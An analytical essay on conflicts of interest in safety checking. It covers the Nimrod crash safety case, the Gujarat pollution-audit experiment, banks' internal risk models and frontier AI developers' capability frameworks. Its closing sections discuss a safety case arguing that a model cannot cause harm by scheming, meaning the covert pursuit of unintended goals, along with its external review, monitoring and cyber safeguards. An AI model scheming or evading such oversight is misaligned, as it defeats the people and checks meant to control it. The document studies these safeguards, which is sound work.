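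BAE Systems, which did most of the work on the safety case, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly true, because most of the wreckage disappeared. But British and American investigators confirmed the main conclusions of the military Board of Inquiry, and Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He was less certain where the fuel came from, but a safety case should have covered fuel near that duct whatever its source.

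### Hazard H73

From 2001 to 2005, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and the Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third. The safety case listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. The table traces H73 through the process, based on the review's executive summary as reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

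| Stage | What happened to H73 |
|---|---|
| BAE's analysis | BAE did not assess it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified" |
| Handover meetings, 2004 | BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task |
| Approval of BAE's work | The project team and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, both signed off |
| The project team's review of outstanding risks | The team graded H73 "Tolerable" |

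BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". At least one hazard, H73, was in both groups, so at least 40 per cent but less than 70 per cent of the hazards had unfinished work. Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained unresolved.

Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the hazard analysis had rated an explosion in the bay "improbable". According to Army Technology, he said a higher grade would have required further action. As with Boeing's "major" grade for MCAS, the low rating meant that nobody had to do the work that might have exposed the mistake.

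The MOD had little evidence for the word "improbable". An explosion required fuel to leak or overflow and then reach a hot surface, but Haddon-Cave found that the MOD had neither monitored trends in fuel leaks nor analysed past failures of the ducts. The Board of Inquiry concluded that for around two decades the MOD had failed to fully recognise the risk from leaks, FlightGlobal reported. From November 2006 the MOD required crews to report every leak, and within two years of the crash the count had passed 300, or about three a week across the fleet, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod Fuel Leaks*. Many were probably small or far from the duct, and the stricter rule will have raised the count. Still, nobody could have justified "improbable" without knowing roughly how often the aircraft leaked.

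In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave called this a missed "wake up call". The MOD treated it as an isolated event and did not reconsider the safety case.

### Three checks with the same weakness

The MOD relied on QinetiQ, a defence technology company, for independent advice. QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and did not check whether BAE had graded the risks sensibly or had evidence that the precautions worked. It then broke the relevant regulations by signing off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Independent quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that QinetiQ had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience". QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the review.

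The MOD's project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case and did not read BAE's reports carefully. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the handover and approval took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

On paper, three organisations had examined the aircraft. But several checkers can fail together, like the two emergency pumps that the same bad maintenance disables. Suppose that each of three checkers misses a serious hazard one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008, or 1 in 125. Now suppose that in one case in ten a shared belief stops all of them from looking. The probability becomes

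0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107,

or about 1 in 9. A fourth checker with the same belief would only reduce it to about 1 in 10.

The shared belief was that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A good record is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a fleet flies a hypothetical 300,000 hours without a certain kind of accident, statisticians can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3 / 300,000 = 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in civil aviation. Part of the Nimrod's record also came from before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, in about 1989. By the early 2000s the MOD was flying the fleet harder, and had postponed its retirement because the replacement was late.

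The scope of the work reinforced the belief. The task was to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave compared this to archaeology, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, could have described how the aircraft behaved after three decades of wear, but they had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

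Money and time were also short. In the chapter of his review titled *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes how the MOD's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for aircraft. Baber's project team had to save money, reorganise, keep ageing aircraft flying and complete the safety case. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

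Commercial ties left nobody with a strong reason to reopen the work. BAE was assessing an aircraft that its predecessors had designed and modified. QinetiQ was advising a customer that wanted the job finished, and awkward questions would have delayed it. Haddon-Cave criticised the relationships among all three organisations, and said that military safety cases in general tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted.

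The MOD and QinetiQ also deferred to BAE. They had an excuse for trusting it because it knew the aircraft best, and each one's signature made the other's look better founded. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking".

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, thinks the safety case format is partly to blame. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People writing such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour, which is known as confirmation bias. The regulator then starts from the applicant's argument and may adopt the applicant's way of thinking, although it should act as an adversary.

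The Nimrod fits this description well. One of Haddon-Cave's twelve criticisms of military safety cases was that they set out to argue that a platform was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He also warned about the large diagrams engineers use to lay out these arguments, in which the top box states the conclusion before anyone has done the analysis.

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin was not persuaded, and asked in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Ladkin, 2014) why civil aviation's delegated engineers don't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades". Part of the answer has since come from the 737 MAX. Boeing's staff had evidence of a pilot reacting slowly and of a vulnerable sensor, and chose the reassuring interpretation each time.

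In the same thread, Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, pointed out that the industries with the best accident records, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive rules instead of safety cases. The MAX also complicates this argument. Boeing worked under such rules, but because it had graded the hazard as mild, the ban on single failures did not apply. Confirmation bias therefore seems to be a danger wherever applicants analyse their own products, and abandoning safety cases would remove only some of it.

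Defenders of safety cases concede much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used, and wanted the MOD to keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety.

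A new name is unlikely to change much by itself. Haddon-Cave's proposals about authorship were more substantial. He wanted the armed services or their regulator to write the document themselves, keep it short, and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role. This would take the work away from outsiders, who had often never seen the aircraft whose safety cases they wrote. Scrutiny can still be independent if people who know a system well write about its risks and someone else has the job of challenging what they write.

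### A written counter-case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) observes that outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias, but that they usually arrive late and only occasionally. It proposes building challenge into every step of a safety case. One of its tools is the counter-case, a full argument, with evidence, that the main claim is false. Someone writing a counter-case for the Nimrod would have had to argue that the aircraft was not safe to fly and find the most convincing route to a disaster. An obvious first step would have been to ask where fuel could touch something hot.

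Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that this would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human, and that the model did not have both. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They followed a rule of Leveson's and set out to show that the system was unsafe. Six people worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total.

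They argued in three counter-cases that DeepMind's tests could not show that the dangerous abilities were absent, that the company relied too much on human oversight, and that testing a product is not enough without also examining the organisation that makes it.

The reviewers' most concrete finding was two counter-examples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment. The second example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents that required no stealth, though a saboteur might need only one harmful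 change that looked like an honest mistake.

It is hard to say how much the counter-cases contributed, because no second team spent four person-months on an ordinary review for comparison. The reviewers found the CrowdStrike example by searching for exceptions to one premise, but they noticed some of the most basic gaps, such as the missing definition of "severe harm", when they first checked the scope of the argument. They also tried a formal method of weighing the evidence and found the exercise instructive, but did not find its results directly useful.

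### Objections that must be answered

Bloomfield and Rushby call a recorded objection a "defeater". Whoever writes a safety case must search for defeaters throughout the argument. They must then either show by closer analysis that each one is mistaken or change the system or the argument to deal with it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the idea to AI. It calls writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, since a developer might, without any dishonesty, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. One objection it lists is that evaluators under pressure might bias the tasks, and once that objection is written down, somebody has to explain how the tasks were chosen.

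The Nimrod case shows that a written record is not enough. BAE's files listed H73 as open, so anyone who read them could have seen that the work was incomplete. The listing did not protect the crew because an open hazard did not prevent approval, and the project team could later close it with the word "Tolerable". Under a stricter procedure, an unanswered objection would block approval unless a named person accepted the risk in writing. The person who raised the objection, or someone else outside the project, would decide whether the answer was good enough.

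AI safety cases do not yet follow such a procedure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example with a table of objections, some still open, and warns readers not to treat the open ones as evidence that the case will fail. The warning is fair, because an open objection may turn out to be mistaken, but it does not settle whether a release could go ahead in the meantime. Barrett and colleagues would allow an objection to stay open only if someone had assessed the remaining risk and accepted it. DeepMind listed several objections to its own argument but did not estimate the risks they left or explain why those risks were acceptable.

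### A team with a reason to find flaws

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, has pointed out that a safety case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to attack it, and that the second is too often missing. Haddon-Cave repeated the point in his 2017 speech. Even willing reviewers can spend their time on the wrong things. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, reviewers who have to dig through a document to find its argument may end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

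Practitioners have mixed views of ordinary review. In the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one said a big open discussion between authors and several reviewers was the best way to gain confidence. Another thought colleagues put too much faith in peer review. Some distinguished rigorously questioning an argument from checking its spelling, notation or style.

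Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers each work out the hazards alone before they read the developer's list or hear one another's views. This addresses the problem of shared beliefs and requires little beyond time. Paying reviewers a bonus for each serious flaw that an outsider confirms could also help. The bonus should depend on severity, since it could otherwise encourage trivial objections. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution produces long documents full of unnecessary evidence and can lead to the rejection of good systems.

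There is little direct evidence that any of these methods finds more errors than a careful ordinary review. Leveson complained in 2014 that advocates of safety cases had not collected comparative evidence for them, and the same complaint applies to the proposed remedies. The interviews record opinions, and the DeepMind review is a single demonstration. A better test would be inexpensive. Researchers could take old safety cases with known flaws, disguise them, and give them to two groups of reviewers with equal time. One group would review them as usual, and the other would write the case against them. The researchers would then count the serious flaws each group found and the false alarms it raised.

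### An appeal outside the project

Finding a flaw achieves little if the project's managers can dismiss it. In July 1998 an airworthiness review team warned the MOD that the Nimrod force had too few people and too much to do, and that this threatened safe standards. According to notes of a meeting that September, the warnings were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". When Haddon-Cave visited RAF Kinloss ten years later, junior staff told him much the same things the 1998 team had reported.

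Over the same period, the MOD removed several of the people who might have heard such a warning. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, let the Inspectorate of Flight Safety disappear and removed a senior tier of airworthiness oversight above the project leader. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when that tier was removed.

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority to control military airworthiness. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) reports that in December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government was implementing the review, including by creating a military aviation authority. Such a body must be able to ground an aircraft, and engineers must be able to approach it directly, if it is to overrule a project team that has convinced itself the aircraft is safe. Boeing's delegated engineers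 mostly could not approach the FAA directly.

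## Who chooses and pays the checker: pollution auditors and bank risk models

QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, worked for a customer that wanted the safety case finished. This one failure cannot show whether QinetiQ would have been stricter under a different arrangement. An experiment with polluting factories in India gives better evidence, because researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors for a random half of the factories. Banking offers another test, because several banks often estimate the risk of the same borrower and their estimates can be compared.

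### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chose and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the factory's air emissions and waste water, and reported the readings.

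The court had tried to keep auditors honest. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the board could strike off any auditor who filed false reports. The board also punished polluters, and in one year it cut off utilities to about one in ten of the factories that the researchers later studied.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. Proper sampling and laboratory work cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal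 review. Because the board ignored the audits, the industry went to court to have them abolished, but lost.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

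- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

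Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare ordinary audit reports with readings close to the true pollution levels.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 73 per cent of factories were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, and only 7 per cent were above it. The colleges found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

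The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. The cluster alone would not prove that anyone was lying, because factories might have cleaned up just enough to pass, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most of them already met. In either case, though, the colleges' readings would have clustered too. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, so some factories looked dirtier on paper than they were. Duflo and colleagues suspect that auditors wrote down a narrow pass by default, because it took no effort and attracted no attention.

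Across all pollutants, the auditors reported that 84.5 per cent of readings met the limit, while the colleges found that 55.7 per cent did. So 28.8 per cent of all readings were false passes.

### What the new terms changed

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found in that band | 19% | 14% |
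| False passes as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false passes without replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The terms of the job evidently mattered more than the auditor's character. Many firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at factories under the new system than at its other clients.

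Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. This result is less certain than the finding on false passes. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

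Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Honest reports probably changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to penalise the factory. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a factory was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

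### Which parts made the difference

Every factory in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the changes separately, and expected them to work only in combination. If nobody re-measured the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take the measurements.

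Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the accuracy bonus began. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but nobody randomised the start date, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that re-measurement improves accuracy. After the colleges had checked a firm's work at a factory under the old system, the firm reported more accurately at factories under that system, apparently because it realised that someone might check there too.

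The researchers could rule out that better-paid auditors become more honest in general, because the same firms would then have improved at all their clients. But nobody knows what random assignment or pooled payment would achieve on its own.

### Whether the reform lasted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and did not introduce them across the state until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can choose them, and factories pay a set fee, but the board left out on-site re-measurement. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by an organisation that funded the experiment, reports that officials were still checking the audit reports themselves four years later. None of the officials explained why. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or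 money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms and made no change.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later reviewed audit reports on 26 Gujarat plants for 2017–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on the state's air pollution, describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the audit reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. These findings don't prove that the old bias had returned, because CAG did not say whether the auditors' readings were too low, and its sample included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the factories in the experiment. The board had dropped random re-measurement, which would have settled the question.

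National rules have since adopted another part of the package. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require auditors to be assigned at random and bar those with family or financial ties to the plant. But they also let a plant commission an audit itself and leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that comes from who pays the auditor. The National Productivity Council, an autonomous body under the commerce ministry, will certify the auditors and monitor their performance, according to an official notice in TaxTMI's *NPC Assigned Responsibility for Managing Environmental Audit System and Capacity Building*. The rules do not list re-measuring a sample of readings among the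 council's duties.

The government introduced the scheme largely because its regulators were short of staff. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. A regulator that hires private auditors for this reason is also likely to lack the staff to recheck their work.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. They usually prefer to hold less capital than regulators want. Under the international rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, riskier loans require more capital, and large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk. The crucial input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Supervisors must approve each model, but many banks have more than 100 of them, with thousands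 of parameters.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested these estimates with loan records from Germany's central bank. Supervisors approved a bank's models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for loans under its own models.

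Many firms borrowed from two such banks at once, with one loan under each set of rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default in the coming year, which does not depend on the loan's size or collateral. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare an estimate that saved the bank money with one that did not, for the same firm in the same year. They also allowed for differences between banks.

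The banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they were used to set required capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Yet the banks' losses on these loans and the interest rates they charged were similar or higher. The banks seem to have known about risks that they did not report.

Banks also understated risk most where they gained most from doing so. The understatement was larger for safe borrowers, because required capital rises fastest at low default probabilities, and for banks that were short of capital or whose main business was lending. Banks that could estimate more of the inputs themselves also understated risk more. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that if banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

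Banks' estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual default rates by more than their estimates for loans made in the year before it. The gap was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues think that the models became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them, and that the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce those requirements. This is what drift would look like, because banks did not generally lower a borrower's estimate when an existing loan moved to the new rules. An inspector who went through the old loans would not have found a date on which the bank cut the numbers.

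### What a shared borrower reveals

A single estimate of default risk is almost impossible to refute. If a bank gives a firm a 0.38 per cent chance of default, the median in the German data, the firm will almost certainly survive the year whether the true figure is 0.38 or 0.51 per cent. Even among 1,000 such firms, the bank would expect about four defaults at the lower rate and five at the higher. Among 10,000, it would expect 38 or 51, a noticeable difference, but the bank could still blame a recession for the extra defaults.

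Comparing two banks' estimates for the same firms avoids both problems. Nobody has to wait for a default, and a recession affects both sets of borrowers equally because they are the same firms. Suppose honest estimates for a given firm typically differ by a factor of two, in either direction. Over 100 shared borrowers, the random differences largely cancel, leaving an average gap of about 7 per cent. If one bank's estimates are 25 per cent lower on average, that is very unlikely to be chance.

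American banks often share a loan in a group called a syndicate. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared syndicate members' risk estimates for the same loan and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The result held after they allowed for permanent differences between banks, so it wasn't just because some banks are always optimistic. The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information.

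The German study found the largest bias among safe borrowers, while the American study found it among risky borrowers. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) suggest in *Supranational Supervision* that supervisors may audit the models differently. Banks would then bias their estimates where their own supervisor was least likely to notice.

The evidence of bias in banks' risk estimates is that they are lower for the banks, and on the loans, where a low estimate benefits the bank most. Disagreement between banks is not enough to show bias. In research published by the Federal Reserve Board, nine banks gave substantially different default probabilities for loans they shared, but only a few were consistently above or below the median bank. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces some of the disagreement to differences in credit models and private information.

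The same approach would improve on Lochbaum's comparison of nuclear owners' figures with the regulator's, because the bank studies did not select loans for having a high estimate from one side.

### A more distant supervisor

Supervisors had approved the German banks' models, so they were part of the problem. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervising the euro area's largest banks, while national authorities kept the smaller ones. Haselmann and colleagues used this change to compare supervisors in the same way, by looking at German firms that borrowed from both ECB-supervised and nationally supervised banks.

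Risk weights are the percentages that determine how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. Under the national supervisor, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same firm, even though the large banks' loss rates on these loans were 0.6 points higher. After the ECB took over, the large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the smaller banks', closing most of the gap. Among banks of similar size, those whose supervisory teams had fewer members from the bank's own country also reported higher risk. The rules were the same throughout, so the national supervisor had evidently been lenient towards its largest banks.

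But the more distant supervisor also seemed to know less. The large banks' models got worse at predicting which of their safer borrowers would default, while the models of banks under local supervision improved. The large banks also cut back their riskier lending, and some of it moved to smaller banks with less sophisticated risk management. A more distant checker may be harder to influence, but it has to find another way to get the knowledge a closer one would have had.

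### Floors and benchmark portfolios

Regulators have kept banks' own models but limited what a bank can gain from them. The main limit is the output floor, which the Basel Committee, the body behind the international rules, agreed in 2017. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, with its own models and again under the standard rules. It must then use

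the larger of (own models' total) and (0.725 × standard total).

If the standard rules give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion under the full floor of 72.5 per cent. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 per cent in January 2025, raised it to 55 per cent for 2026, and is due to raise it to 72.5 per cent by 2030. At the 2026 level, this bank could still use its own €60 billion. The United Kingdom has set January 2027 as the start date for its version.

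The floor limits the damage from bias without detecting it. A bank whose honest total would be €95 billion could report €80 billion and stay above the floor. Another bank with unusually safe loans and an honest total of €60 billion would have to hold extra capital anyway. Once a bank is at the floor, it also has less reason to make its models accurate. Despite these drawbacks, regulators can apply the floor without proving that a particular model is wrong, which is very hard to do with thousands of parameters.

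Supervisors can look for bias by having every bank estimate the risk of the same set of borrowers, called a benchmark portfolio. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, coordinates these exercises regularly. They allow the same comparison as a shared loan, even between banks that have few borrowers in common. However, a benchmark can show only that one bank is more optimistic than the rest, so it cannot reveal a mistake that all the banks share. A bank that fears standing out may also move its estimate towards the median, regardless of its own data.

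### Applying the remedies to AI

In Gujarat an engineer could repeat a pollution reading ten days later, and enough loans default each year to expose a bad risk model. Catastrophic AI failures can't be used to check a developer's estimate in this way. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The probability of ten years without one is 99.9 per cent if the developer is right and 99.0 per cent if it is wrong. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about which figure was correct, and by then the developer would have replaced the AI model many times.

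| Remedy | What it requires | Use for catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Several qualified checkers | Possible, with few checkers to choose from |
| Payment from a pool | Someone to collect and distribute the money | Possible |
| Re-measurement | Something that can be measured twice | Possible for the evidence, not for the final probability |
| Pay for accuracy | A known correct answer | Possible only for test results and frequent, smaller incidents |
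| Common benchmarks | Several estimates of the same system | Shows who is more optimistic, not who is right |
| Floor | A rule that does not use the company's estimate | Possible, but nobody knows where to set it |

Re-measurement is useful here because a risk estimate depends on many smaller findings that an outsider can repeat. A checker could rerun a random fifth of a developer's tests for dangerous abilities, without saying in advance which ones, or reread a random sample of the activity logs that the developer had classed as harmless. A checker could also recheck a random sample of answers to staff surveys. In Anthropic's survey, this could have moved the result in either direction.

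But repeating a test cannot show that it was the right test. The Gujarat auditors had a list of pollutants and a legal limit for each, so they could distort only the readings. An AI developer can also influence how the hazard is defined and which causes count, and accurate readings would not correct those choices. The checker would need to be free to choose some of the tests itself.

Random assignment and pooled payment do not depend on observing a catastrophe, and they remove an obvious reason for checkers to be lenient. But the evidence for them comes from a package that included re-measurement, so adopting them without re-measurement, as Gujarat did, would be unwise. AI also has far fewer qualified checkers than the 34 audit firms in the experiment's second year, and AI checkers need time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than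 a year where learning about a client is expensive.

Comparing estimates of the same AI model would be worthwhile but much less precise than in banking. If honest estimates differ by a factor of ten and there are only ten models to compare, chance alone could still produce an average gap of about a factor of two, so only a consistent bias of roughly fourfold or more could be detected. Developers could estimate the risk of each other's models as well as their own, but a company might exaggerate the danger from a rival, so some estimates would have to come from people with no stake in either company.

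For AI, the equivalent of an output floor would be a minimum set of safeguards that a developer must have however low its own risk estimate is. Aviation's ban on single failures is such a rule, but it did not cover MCAS because of the hazard grade Boeing itself had assigned. A minimum for AI would therefore need a trigger that the developer does not judge for itself, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Computing power would be a crude measure of danger, but banks' standard rules are crude too, and they are useful as a floor because the bank cannot adjust them.

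## How frontier AI developers assess their own models

AI developers decide for themselves when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. These thresholds determine when a company should add safeguards. Unlike the acceptance thresholds in aviation and nuclear power, they do not set how much risk may remain afterwards.

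METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### From threshold to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic defines the research threshold most exactly. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a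 normal year, effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic's staff write a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, they describe what the models can do, judge how much risk remains after accounting for safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, after deciding.

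The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy. The same person can therefore both help judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and propose moving that threshold, although the board has to approve the change.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model that reaches High before releasing it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

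OpenAI applied this framework to GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, in August and September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes most of the steps:

1. **Threshold.** A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.
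2. **Tests.** Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones. Experts also set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it found ways to take control of both.
3. **Judgement.** On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.
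4. **Safeguards.** OpenAI credited training that made Astra refuse harmful requests, filters, limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task.
5. **Decision.** OpenAI judged that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and released Astra on 3 September.

The release came 27 days after the company's first public warning. A working attack on a hardened browser was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. The company's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient had much weaker support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, complained that the framework says almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

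Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to METR's description of version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities needed to do so. It has levels for misuse, for AI research and for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities for one such danger.

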